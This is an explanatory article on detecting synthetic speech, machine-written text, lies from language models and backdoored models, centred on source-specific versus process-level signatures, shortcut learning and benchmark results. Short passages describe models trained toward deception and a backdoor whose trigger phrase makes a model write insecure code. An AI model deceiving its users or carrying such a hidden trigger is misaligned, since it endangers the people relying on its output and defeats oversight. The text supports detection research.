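# Source-specific and process-level signatures in detecting AI outputs and AI misbehaviour

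## What is the difference between a source-specific and a process-level signature?

A signature is a measurable feature that is more common in the AI outputs or misbehaviour a detector should flag than in other cases. A source-specific signature is a mark that one or a few known sources leave and others lack. The source may be a particular speech synthesiser, chatbot, or recipe for corrupting a model. A process-level signature follows from the way all sources of a kind produce their output or behaviour. The distinction matters because new sources keep appearing, and detectors trained on examples tend to learn source-specific signatures. A detector that relies on something every synthesiser must do may work on new synthesisers, but there is no particular reason to expect this of one that relies on the quirks of older ones.

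A classic malware scanner compares a file with byte patterns from known malicious programs, so it has no pattern for a new one. Behaviour-based detection monitors what a program does as it runs, such as encrypting hundreds of files in a minute. It can flag a program nobody has seen before, but it also occasionally flags a legitimate backup tool.

A detector decides between two classes by giving each case a numerical score and flagging the case if the score exceeds a threshold. Most detectors get their scoring rule from labelled examples of both classes. A one-class detector models only the genuine class and flags whatever departs from it, although detectors described this way often use synthetic examples too. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes two such speech systems, one that uses synthetic examples for tuning and one that uses them for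 training. An unseen source is one that contributed no data for training the detector or setting its threshold.

### Four detection tasks

Synthetic speech detection separates bona fide speech, which a person spoke, from speech that a machine synthesised or converted from another voice. It grew out of anti-spoofing, which protects systems that verify people by their voices. King describes the typical synthesiser as a pipeline in which a front end determines how to pronounce the text, an acoustic model predicts a compact description of the sound, and a waveform generator turns that description into audio. The waveform generator may be a vocoder, which in recent systems starts from a spectrogram (a map of energy over time and frequency). Many newer synthesisers instead use the decoder of a neural codec, which is a learned audio compressor.

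In speech, an unseen source is a new synthesiser, and the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark includes such sources by design. Its training data cover six synthesis or conversion systems, which the field calls attacks, and its evaluation data cover thirteen, only two of which reuse an algorithm from training (Elabid and Arar, 2026, *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*). It is less clear how new a synthesiser must be to count as unseen, since King cites experiments in which some detectors performed worse on a familiar synthesiser after changes as small as a different random seed.

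Machine-text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. A zero-shot text detector scores a passage by the probabilities that a language model assigns to its tokens, without training on labelled machine text. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of known models' writing. The unseen source here is a new writer, usually a newly released model. Even a zero-shot detector needs a threshold, and if someone sets it using output from certain models, those models are no longer unseen.

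Lie detection is harder to picture because the output may look ordinary. In this setting, a lie is a false answer from a model that can give the true one, typically after an instruction or training has pushed it towards deception. Researchers usually detect lies with a probe, a small classifier, most often linear, trained on the model's internal activations. These are the lists of numbers the model's layers compute while processing text. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer, the baseline probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) estimates the probability of deception as σ(*w*ᵀ*h* + *b*). Here *w* holds one learned weight for each entry of *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

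"Unseen" can mean two things for a probe. The probe may be applied to a new model, in which case *w* is of no direct use because the new model may have a different number of activations, and the same entry may not play the same role. Or it may be applied to a new kind of lie from the model it was trained on. What counts as a new kind is a matter of judgement. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography and then tested on lies about science and history, but the lies shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

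A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model, and its trigger is the input that sets it off. For example, an attacker might slip training examples into the data in which an odd phrase precedes insecure code, so that the model writes secure code unless the phrase appears. The thing to classify is often the whole model rather than a single output. The source is the attack recipe, which covers what the trigger looks like, what behaviour it sets off and how the attacker planted it. The unseen case is a suspect model whose trigger the inspector does not know. The inspector cannot feasibly try every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ triggers of three tokens alone, and a trigger need not be a fixed string.

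### From the mark of one model to a property of the process

Signatures range from source-specific to process-level, and speech offers a clear example of the source-specific end. In *Perceptible or Not?*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) study "passive fingerprints", the traces a generator leaves unintentionally, using classifiers to identify which of ten generators made a recording. In the utterance they plot, each generator has its own pattern of excess and missing energy relative to real speech. When they regenerated recordings with new random seeds, the classifier nearly always attributed them to the same generator.

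Chat models differ in a similar way. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that identified which of five chat models wrote a response 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Shuffling the words in a response lowered accuracy only slightly, so much of the signature must come from word choice. Neither experiment establishes that a signature is unique to one model, only that it differs among the models tested. Four sizes of Qwen2.5 were much harder to tell apart (59.8% accuracy, against 25% for guessing), which suggests that related models share much of their signatures.

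A component-level signature is a mark left by a part that several sources share. Many speech decoders stretch a coarse signal to the full audio rate with transposed convolution, which is equivalent to inserting zeros between samples and then applying a learned filter. If the filter treats the positions unevenly, a constant offset in the signal becomes a steady tone. Liu and Liu (2026) show in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* that the decoder's layout determines the possible frequencies of such tones, which are multiples of the sampling rate at which the signal entered the layer. The OpenVoice synthesiser outputs 22,050 samples per second, and its last two upsampling layers each double the rate. The signal therefore enters the earlier of those layers at 22,050 / (2 × 2) = 5,512.5 samples per second, and a tone may appear at 5,512.5 Hz. Another synthesiser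 with the same layout could produce a tone at the same frequency, but the tone's strength depends on the learned filters, which vary from model to model.

Text generators have no vocoder. Their nearest equivalent is a shared stage of training, in which developers take a model that has already learned from a large corpus and tune it to follow instructions and answer in a chat window. In *SurfacePrint*, Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) trace habits of punctuation and Markdown (the plain-text symbols that encode bold type, headings and lists) largely to this stage. In four of the five model families they compared, the tuned version was easier to distinguish from human writing than the untuned one. They call the result a "production-pipeline fingerprint" and find that models from competing companies partly share it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained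 LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that AI-text detectors flagged tuned models' continuations of human-written openings more often than untuned models'. These companies share methods and conventions but not a block of trained weights, so the word "component" applies more loosely to text than to speech.

Research on images shows why the middle of the scale should have its own name. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, distinguish a generation model, which is one particular set of trained weights, from a component, which is a functional block such as the decoder that turns an internal representation into pixels. They sorted 21 image generators by their last component and found that generators with quite different designs often end in the same type of block.

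A mark that seems to belong to a model can belong to its decoder. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attributed sets of images to families of generators, and changing only the decoder moved all 24 test sets from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 2.1. However, images from three other families kept their original attribution after passing through a different model's encoder and decoder, so the decoder alone cannot explain the attributions. A shared architecture is also not enough to produce a shared mark. Playground v2, which its developers trained from scratch on SDXL's architecture, has a mark as far from SDXL's as from those of the older Stable Diffusion families.

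A process-level signature should appear in the output of every source of a given kind, including sources that nobody has built yet. Clear examples are scarce. King describes a detector of "pop noise", the sound of a speaker's breath reaching the microphone. Because synthetic speech is produced without breath or a microphone, all of it lacks real pops. But an attacker can add pops to a fake, and a person who stands well back from the microphone may produce none.

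For text, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) assume in *Luminol-AIDetect* that language models choose tokens one after another with no plan for the whole, and conjecture that shuffling a passage therefore disrupts machine writing more than human writing. They measure this by perplexity, the exponential of the average −log *p* per token, where *p* is the probability that a small separate language model gives the token in its context. Less predictable text has higher perplexity. In their data, perplexity varies less among machine-written passages than among human ones before shuffling, and more after it. Tests on existing models can support this conjecture but cannot prove it for all language models. The detector also relies on examples despite its "zero-shot" label, since La Cava and Tagarelli fit its score distributions to samples of human and machine text from each domain.

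### Collection artifacts

A detector can also do well by picking up collection artifacts, which are differences between the human and machine texts that arose from how the dataset was assembled. These are neither source-specific nor process-level signatures. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found one in several benchmarks of scientific abstracts. The human abstracts had kept the line wrapping of their original files, while most of the machine abstracts had come from an API as a single block. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. The pattern was reversed in a collection of paper introductions, where 24% of the machine texts and none of the human ones had line breaks, so it is unlikely to be a real property of machine writing.

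The counterpart in speech is the silence at the beginning and end of a recording. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found that these silences tend to be longer in the bona fide recordings in ASVspoof 2019 than in the synthetic ones, and a small network given only the length of the opening silence did far better than chance. The distinction between source-specific and process-level signatures is not perfectly sharp here. As Müller and colleagues note, engineers usually trim silence from synthesisers' training recordings, so a prompt start is to some extent a real property of synthetic speech. But anyone can add half a second of silence to a file, and the makers of a dataset can trim the silence from both real and synthetic recordings.

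### The words in the literature

"Source-specific signature" and "process-level signature" are not standard terms. Researchers call narrow signals fingerprints, artifacts or attack-specific cues, and call broad ones model-agnostic or, in La Cava and Tagarelli's phrase, "structurally invariant". The same word can refer to signals of different breadth. Chen and colleagues use "fingerprint" for the average of the features of one generator's images, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the residue of a production pipeline that several companies' models partly share. "Artifact" covers both the decoder tones that Liu and Liu describe and the stray line breaks that Voznyuk and Grabovoy describe. "Model-agnostic" is the most ambiguous term, because it can mean that a detector needs no access to the model that wrote the text or that its signal occurs in every model's output, and only the first is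 easy to check.

### Measuring how well a detector works

Suppose a speech detector gives these invented scores to ten bona fide and ten synthetic recordings, where a higher score means "more likely synthetic".

| Class | Scores |
|---|---|
| Bona fide | 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 24, 31, 38, 55, 72 |
| Synthetic | 28, 45, 60, 66, 70, 78, 83, 88, 91, 95 |

With the threshold at 50, the detector raises false alarms on two of the ten bona fide recordings (scored 55 and 72) and misses two of the ten synthetic ones (scored 28 and 45). The false-alarm and miss rates are both 20%, so the detector's equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal, is 20%. A lower EER is better, and random scores would give 50%.

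The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case, here a synthetic recording, scores above a random negative one. The table's 10 synthetic and 10 bona fide recordings form 100 pairs. The synthetic recording at 28 outscores six bona fide ones, and the one at 45 outscores eight. Those at 60, 66 and 70 outscore nine each, and the other five outscore all ten. That makes 6 + 8 + 27 + 50 = 91 pairs, an AUROC of 0.91. Chance is 0.5, perfect separation is 1, and a value well below 0.5 means that synthetic recordings tend to score lower than bona fide ones.

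To measure the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, a user first chooses how many false alarms to tolerate. A user who accepts one in ten can set the threshold just above 55, and the detector then catches eight of the ten synthetic recordings, a detection rate of 80%. A user who accepts none must set the threshold above 72 to exclude a single high-scoring bona fide recording, and the detector then misses three more synthetic recordings, which lowers the detection rate to 50%.

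Practical use often requires a false-alarm rate far below 10%, because genuine cases can vastly outnumber synthetic ones. If 100 of 10,000 recordings are synthetic, a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 80 synthetic recordings and 990 genuine ones. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore emphasizes text detectors' detection rates at low false-alarm rates, and Chen and colleagues set their threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate.

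EER and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so they do not reveal when all the scores from an unseen source have shifted. If a change of telephone line added 20 points to every score in the table, the EER would still be 20% and the AUROC 0.91. But a detector already in service with its threshold at 50 would raise false alarms on four of the ten bona fide recordings instead of two. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate also fails to reveal this problem if the evaluator sets a new threshold on the test data instead of keeping the old one.

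## Why does a trained detector learn the source instead of the process?

Training adjusts a classifier to make fewer errors on its labelled examples. Any feature that separates the two classes in those examples helps, whether it comes from the process, from one generator or from the way someone assembled the dataset. If all the machine examples come from one generator, the labels don't distinguish that generator's features from those of machine output in general. The generator's own features often also separate the classes more reliably than the general ones do.

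### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a detector on equal numbers of human items and outputs of one known generator. The detector can use two yes-or-no features, which appear at these invented rates:

| Feature | Known generator | New generator | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark S | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Property P | 80% | 80% | 20% |

S is a source-specific signature and P is a process-level one. We assume the two are independent within each class, so finding one in a human item, for example, does not make the other more or less likely.

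The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly a feature points to the machine class. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the feature's rate in the known generator's outputs to its rate in human items. Finding S contributes ln(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6, and not finding it contributes −4.6. For P, the values are ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.4 and −1.4. If the features are independent and the two classes are the same size, the best classifier adds the two values and flags the item if the sum is positive.

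| | P present | P absent |
|---|---|---|
| S present | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| S absent | −3.2 | −6.0 |

The sign depends on S alone, so P never changes a decision. This classifier errs on 1% of items like those in its training data, whereas a rule based on P alone would err on 20%. But the classifier catches only 1% of the new generator's outputs, the same rate at which it flags human work. The rule based on P would catch 80% of each generator's outputs, but it would also flag 20% of human items.

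P still affects the scores. Most of the new generator's outputs score −3.2 and most human items score −6.0, which gives an AUROC of 0.79, almost as good as P alone (0.80). A threshold just below −3.2 would catch 80% of the new outputs with 21% false alarms. However, it would raise the error rate on the training data from 1% to over 10%, so a developer who has only those data would not choose it. The AUROC again doesn't show that the detector misses nearly all the new outputs at the threshold in use.

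Real networks can do worse than this ideal classifier. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two features and amplified the less predictive one to make it more available. With enough amplification, networks relied on it more than the ideal classifier would, and sometimes preferred it to the better predictor. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. A network might therefore rely on S even when P predicts the label better, for example if S is a steady tone and P is a subtle statistical property of the whole recording.

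### Shortcut learning

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) describes a real detector that behaved much like the one in the example. It was trained on 360,000 real images and 360,000 made by ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is an older type of image generator. It caught 63% and 59% of the images from two other GANs, but only 3% to 5% of the images from two diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and from the image generator DALL-E. Its accuracy on real images stayed near 99%.

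Ojha and colleagues call the real class a "sink" because the detector classified everything without the GANs' mark as real. They found a repeating pattern in the average frequency spectra of two GANs but not in those of the diffusion models, and suggest that the detector had learned to detect it. The detector's partial success on other GANs suggests that it learned a signature of components they share with ProGAN, rather than one unique to ProGAN.

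They instead took features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and left those features unchanged. They labelled each test image real or fake according to its nearest neighbour among the real and ProGAN images. This raised accuracy on unseen diffusion and autoregressive models by 25.9 percentage points. The original detector still did worse than the CLIP method when they tuned its threshold on the test images, so a badly placed threshold was only part of its problem.

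This kind of failure is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging test conditions. In one of its examples, a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in some cases from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. The usual test on a random held-out part of the same data cannot reveal such a rule, because the shortcut works there too.

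A detector's shortcut may be a source-specific signature or a collection artifact. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) divides things somewhat differently for speech, separating traces intrinsic to synthesis, incidental choices of a particular pipeline (such as how much silence it leaves), and the effects of transmission. A noisy telephone line can harm any detector's performance, so a drop does not by itself prove that the detector learned a shortcut. The paper tests for one by altering the suspected shortcut while leaving the speech unchanged.

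### Silence in speech recordings

The silences at the ends of ASVspoof 2019 recordings, which tend to be longer in bona fide speech, show how much a shortcut can contribute to a benchmark score. Müller and colleagues gave a small network only the length of the opening silence, and it reached an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation set, compared with 31.1% on the development set, which contains the same six attacks as the training data. The shortcut worked better on the evaluation set, where most attacks were new, because more of the new attacks had silences short enough to give them away. Even when whole synthesisers are held back for testing, a detector can still score well by using a collection artifact that is present throughout the dataset.

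Detectors that received the full audio seem to have used the silences as well. A recurrent network trained on untrimmed recordings had an EER of 7.4%, which rose to 35.3% when Müller and colleagues trimmed the test recordings. The network may have done worse only because it coped badly with recordings that start abruptly. But RawNet2, an established detector, also did worse when trained on trimmed recordings, with an EER of 15.5% instead of 3.6%. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from a legitimate cue, because silence in a real recording contains faint room and microphone noise that a synthesiser may fail to imitate. Trimming removes that noise along with the difference in the length of the silences.

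Using features learned for another purpose does not stop a detector from learning the source. Elabid and Arar took WavLM, a speech model trained without any spoofing labels, froze it, and trained a small classifier on each of its 12 layers. When they trimmed silence from only the test recordings, the equal error rate rose by between 6.3 and 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. The effect also varied by attack, from a rise of more than 16 points for one to a slight fall for another. The classifier can evidently find the silence cue in features that nobody tuned to contain it, so frozen features like those Ojha and colleagues used do not protect against a collection artifact.

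More training data does not necessarily solve the problem either. Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of digital silence to the start of synthetic recordings and measured detection cost, an error score that combines misses and false alarms. For a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, the score rose from 0.004 to roughly 0.26. Adding training data from the newer ASVspoof 5 made the increase smaller, but the score still rose about seventeenfold. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 had trimmed the silences in its evaluation data, but the old imbalance remained in the training data.

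A version trained on randomly trimmed and otherwise altered recordings was much less sensitive to added silence, but its cost on unaltered recordings was already 0.203. Rubio and colleagues describe this detector as decoupled from the shortcut, which seems fair. It was still no more accurate on the padded recordings than the detector that relied on silence.

### Line breaks in scientific abstracts

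Voznyuk and Grabovoy's audit is the most detailed study of a collection artifact in text. It covers ten sets of scientific writing (abstracts, paper introductions and peer reviews) from six published resources. In each set, language models wrote the machine texts from a title or prompt rather than by rewriting human ones.

They first tested a logistic regression classifier that used 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation rates, but not the words themselves. It reached a macro-F1 between 0.833 and 0.997. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that the detector finds), and macro-F1 averages it over the human and machine classes. On three sets of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, the classifier beat all three detectors they first compared it with.

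Four formatting features accounted for most of that success: the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. On their own they gave an AUROC of 0.996 on the abstracts from M4, a collection covering several generators, and 0.997 and 0.943 on the two related sets. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy normalised the formatting, the 27-feature classifier's macro-F1 fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on these three sets and by at most 0.03 on the other seven.

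An artifact in the data does not prove that any detector uses it, so they also reformatted machine texts without changing the words. They gave each text the line lengths, spacing and punctuation style typical of the human texts in its set. As a control, they applied the typical machine formatting in the same way. On the arXiv sets, human formatting reversed 42% to 58% of one public detector's correct decisions, over and above the control. RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphrasing model, showed almost no dependence on formatting by their main measure, the average change in score.

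In the paper introductions, only the machine texts had line breaks, so they could be used to test whether line breaks influence the public detector. If they do, machine formatting should reverse more of the detector's correct decisions there than human formatting. It reversed 42% of them, compared with 8% for human formatting.

Whether a detector can exploit the line breaks depends on its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained two language models as detectors. RoBERTa's tokenizer preserves line breaks and repeated spaces. DeBERTa's discards them, so that model receives the same tokens whether or not the text is wrapped. The macro-F1 scores on held-out texts from the same set differed accordingly:

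| Set of abstracts | 27 surface features | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

RoBERTa looks like the best detector in this table, but when Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested the RoBERTa detectors on four sets they describe as format-clean, macro-F1 fell to 0.333 on each. A detector that gives every text the same label gets this score on a balanced test set. The chosen class has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. The other class has an F1 of 0, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

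Normalising the formatting before training raised the average on those four sets to 0.652. It also lowered RoBERTa's scores on the arXiv sets by 0.225, since the detector could no longer count line breaks. The improvement is large, but 0.652 is still a poor score, so removing this artifact did not produce a general detector of machine writing.

They also tried giving less weight to the training examples that surface features already classified well. On the arXiv sets, those features classified nearly everything with about 99% confidence, so almost no weight remained. On the SemEval-2024 abstracts, both models predicted only one class.

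Across the ten sets, Voznyuk and Grabovoy found no relationship between how easily surface features separate a set and how poorly detectors trained on it transfer. The correlation between the surface classifier's score and the drop in performance on other sets was −0.16, well within what chance would produce. The surface score did predict how strongly the public detector relied on formatting, with a correlation of 0.94.

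Ten sets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the average drop may hide one. A detector that learned line breaks from one arXiv set can use them on the other two, which makes its average drop smaller. A detector trained on a set without formatting artifacts can still learn a source-specific signature. In three of the sets, all the machine abstracts come from ChatGPT, and simple word counts separate them from human abstracts almost perfectly. Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard this as a real difference in style, but data from one chatbot cannot show whether machines generally share that style.

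### Training on many sources

Training on many generators weakens each generator's mark, because no single mark then covers the whole machine class, but a mark can still be stronger evidence than P. Suppose the developer in the worked example trains on equal numbers of outputs from ten generators, each with its own mark that appears in 99% of its outputs and 1% of everything else. Each mark then appears in only about 11% of the machine examples, but its log-likelihood ratio is still 2.4, compared with 1.4 for P.

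The classifier can also memorise the list. A rule that flags any item bearing at least one of the ten marks catches 99% of the known generators' outputs and flags 9.6% of human items, for an average error of about 5%. This is well below P's 20%, so training still favours the marks. On an eleventh generator, the rule catches only 9.6% of outputs, the same rate at which it flags human items. The list's error rises to P's level only at around fifty generators, and that number would be higher if the marks were rarer in human items.

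*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of when a learner would switch to such a list. It treats learning as compression, in which the learner picks the rule that minimizes *L* + *N* × *D*. *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits needed to record each label because the rule predicts it imperfectly. With few examples, the learner picks a simple rule even if it predicts less well. As *N* grows, the learner eventually switches to the more predictive rule, however complicated it is.

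This can happen quickly, as in the original one-generator example. Recording the label takes an average of 0.08 bits per example given whether S is present, but 0.72 bits given only P. Using S therefore takes 0.64 fewer bits per example, so even if S took 1,000 more bits to describe than P, it would make up the difference after about 1,560 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to decide whether the digit was above or below 5. Each image had a small watermark from a set of patterns specific to its "environment", which stands in for a generator. The digit's shape predicted the label reliably in every environment. The watermarks predicted it better, but only for a network that had memorised them. As the training set grew, networks first relied more on shape and then switched to the watermarks. Across the experiments, the predicted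 and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The setting is artificial, and its features are much easier to separate than those of real text or speech, but the results show that adding data can make a detector less robust.

Adding generators to the training data differs from adding more examples from the same ones, because each new generator adds another source. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 image generators and found that detection improved as the number of generators in training grew, even when the generators had similar designs. This is good evidence that training on more generators helps, but it doesn't establish what the detectors learned. Most of the generators were latent diffusion models, which end in a decoder, so some of the improvement could come from component-level signatures.

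The choice of sources may matter as much as their number. *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection* (Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) removed pairs of attacks from the six in the ASVspoof 2019 training set. Removing one particular pair raised one detector's equal error rate from 0.6% to 17.8%, while removing any other pair left it at 1.6% or less.

A developer can also penalise the detector for learning each generator's marks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, found that the features of a detector trained on several image generators formed a separate cluster for each generator, as one would expect if it had learned their individual marks. They therefore trained a second network to recognise each generator's patterns from those features, and trained the detector to make this task harder while still separating real from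 generated images. They report accuracy about 11 percentage points higher than earlier methods. But the penalty can only remove differences among the generators in the training set. If they all share a decoder, its mark does not help to tell them apart, so the detector can still rely on it.

### Training on paired data

A developer can make the two classes alike in everything except the process, instead of adding sources. Each machine item then has a human counterpart with the same content, speaker and file format. A feature shared by both members of a pair is equally common in the two classes, so its log-likelihood ratio is ln 1 = 0 and it doesn't help the detector tell them apart. This matching deals with collection artifacts directly, including ones that nobody has noticed.

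In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of face manipulation on 720 real videos and four manipulated versions of each, then evaluated it on 14 benchmark datasets. They conclude that pairing each fake with the footage it came from is essential for avoiding shortcuts, because the detector must then learn the traces of manipulation rather than differences between unrelated videos.

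But pairing does not remove mark S. If one generator makes all the machine halves, S is still in 99% of them and 1% of the human halves. The pairs isolate whatever the developer did to produce the machine version. That may be only part of what real generators do, or it may also happen to genuine material.

Both problems occur in audio. In *Generalising AI-Music Detection*, Bordovský describes training a detector to distinguish real music from the same music passed through a neural codec. The two versions differ only in the codec's effects, and the detector needs no generated music for training. He notes that the detector may flag real music that a streaming service has compressed with such a codec, and miss music from a generator that uses a different kind of decoder. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) makes the same objection for speech,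 and *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that training on codec-processed speech led detectors to associate codec traces with fakes.

### Modelling only the human class

Strict one-class detection uses no machine examples, so it cannot learn the marks of particular generators. Instead, it scores a feature by how rare it is in human items, for example as −ln *p*, where *p* is the feature's rate among those items. Suppose a new generator leaves a mark T in 99% of its outputs, and T appears in 1% of human items. T scores −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 even though the developer has never seen the generator. But the detector can use T only if its features capture it in some form.

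The weakness is that human items can have rare features too. An unfamiliar microphone or an uncommon dialect can be as rare in the developer's data as a synthesiser's mark. A detector that checks fifty independent features, each present in 1% of human items, and flags an item with any of them will flag 39% of human items. Property P scores only −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6, because a fifth of human items have it. A generator whose outputs have P but no rare marks would therefore get low scores from this detector, even though P is four times as common in machine outputs as in human ones.

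## How do speech deepfake detectors perform on a synthesiser they have not met?

Detectors trained on a single older benchmark often fail on newer synthesisers. An equal error rate (EER) below 1% on the benchmark can rise to 20% to 50% on other recordings. Detectors trained on more varied recordings do much better, and several commercial ones have EERs below 1% on a benchmark whose organisers keep the test attacks out of the training data. However, some of this improvement comes from training on compressed and noisy audio, and the published comparisons don't list the synthesisers used to train the commercial detectors.

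### The ASVspoof benchmarks

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges that supply labelled recordings for training and then test detectors mostly on attacks absent from those recordings. The 2019 edition is still the usual training set for academic detectors. The deepfake track of the 2021 edition added voice-conversion systems from other competitions and compressed the recordings by various methods. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) reports that the best entry's error rate fell over 42 days of development, then jumped above its starting level on day 43, when the evaluation data introduced new attacks and compression methods.

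ASVspoof 5 uses 32 attacks, with eight for training, eight for development and sixteen for evaluation. Entrants can therefore tune their detectors on attacks outside the training set without using the evaluation set. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report from a company that sells a detector, describes the evaluation set. It contains 138,688 bona fide and 542,086 synthetic recordings, and every attack appears under twelve conditions, including telephone codecs, MP3 compression and Bluetooth transmission. Some attacks also apply filters designed to fool detectors.

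Entrants could compete under closed rules, which allowed only the official training data, or open rules, which allowed outside data. The best open entry had an EER of 2.59%, compared with 29.12% for the organisers' baseline. However, the evaluation attacks were not necessarily unseen under the open rules. One of the sixteen is YourTTS, a public synthesiser that other research collections also include, so an entrant could have trained on its output without using the evaluation data.

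### What each kind of detector relies on

Early detectors use spectral features, which summarise how a recording's energy is spread over frequency in each short slice of time. A statistical model or small network classifies these features. Such a detector can use only the irregularities its designer chose to measure. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on speech from three voice-cloning systems whose speech was also in the training data. A spectral detector had an EER of 12.43%, while the newer designs described below had between 0.83% and 1.37%.

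AASIST, a standard academic detector since 2022, has only about 300,000 parameters. Learned filters convert the raw waveform into a representation of frequency and time, and a graph attention network learns which frequency regions and moments to compare. The design doesn't specify what to look for, so AASIST relies on whatever separates real from fake speech in its training data. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Beheshti, Rostami and Chen, 2026) attributes its failures on other data to reliance on the artifacts of particular vocoders. This is plausible, but the silences in ASVspoof 2019 could also explain them.

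OC-Softmax is a training objective that teaches the detector to give all bona fide recordings similar features, close to one learned direction, and to push the features of synthetic recordings away from it. At test time, the detector flags any recording whose features are too far from the bona fide cluster. This is meant to base the decision on bona fide speech instead of a list of attacks, although the training attacks still help shape the features. Beheshti and colleagues note that the features also still depend on the acoustic conditions of the training recordings.

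Most recent detectors pass audio through a self-supervised model such as XLS-R and feed its activations to a classifier, sometimes the one from AASIST. XLS-R learned from 436,000 hours of speech in many languages by filling in masked stretches of audio, without labels for real and fake. Its early layers mainly represent acoustic detail, its middle layers pronunciation and rhythm, and its late layers linguistic content. The classifier still has to learn from labelled examples which differences in the activations indicate synthesis.

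### Detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019

In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) compare 12 public and three commercial detectors on 14 test sets, and maintain a leaderboard. Eleven of the public detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019. The table gives the equal error rates (EERs, %) of three of them on the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set and four other collections. XLSR+SLS, one of the three, combines XLS-R's layers using learned weights.

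| Test set | AASIST | AASIST's classifier on XLS-R features | XLSR+SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| In-the-Wild (fakes of public figures found online) | 43.0 | 11.2 | 7.5 |
| DFADD (diffusion and flow-matching synthesisers) | 41.9 | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 35.5 | 16.2 | 18.8 |
| SONAR (recent text-to-speech systems) | 57.5 | 46.1 | 24.7 |

XLS-R features helped on every new set, but the error rate of the best detector on SONAR was still a hundred times what it was on ASVspoof 2019. AASIST's EER of 57.5% on SONAR is worse than chance, so it tended to rate the synthetic speech as more genuine than the real recordings.

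These failures are typical. Selvarajan and colleagues summarise several other studies in which detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had EERs of roughly 19% to 39% on newer collections. In one of these studies, a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 23.8% on the SpeechFake collection, but the same design had an EER of 3.5% when trained on other recordings from SpeechFake. The newer fakes evidently contained something that the detector could learn to find.

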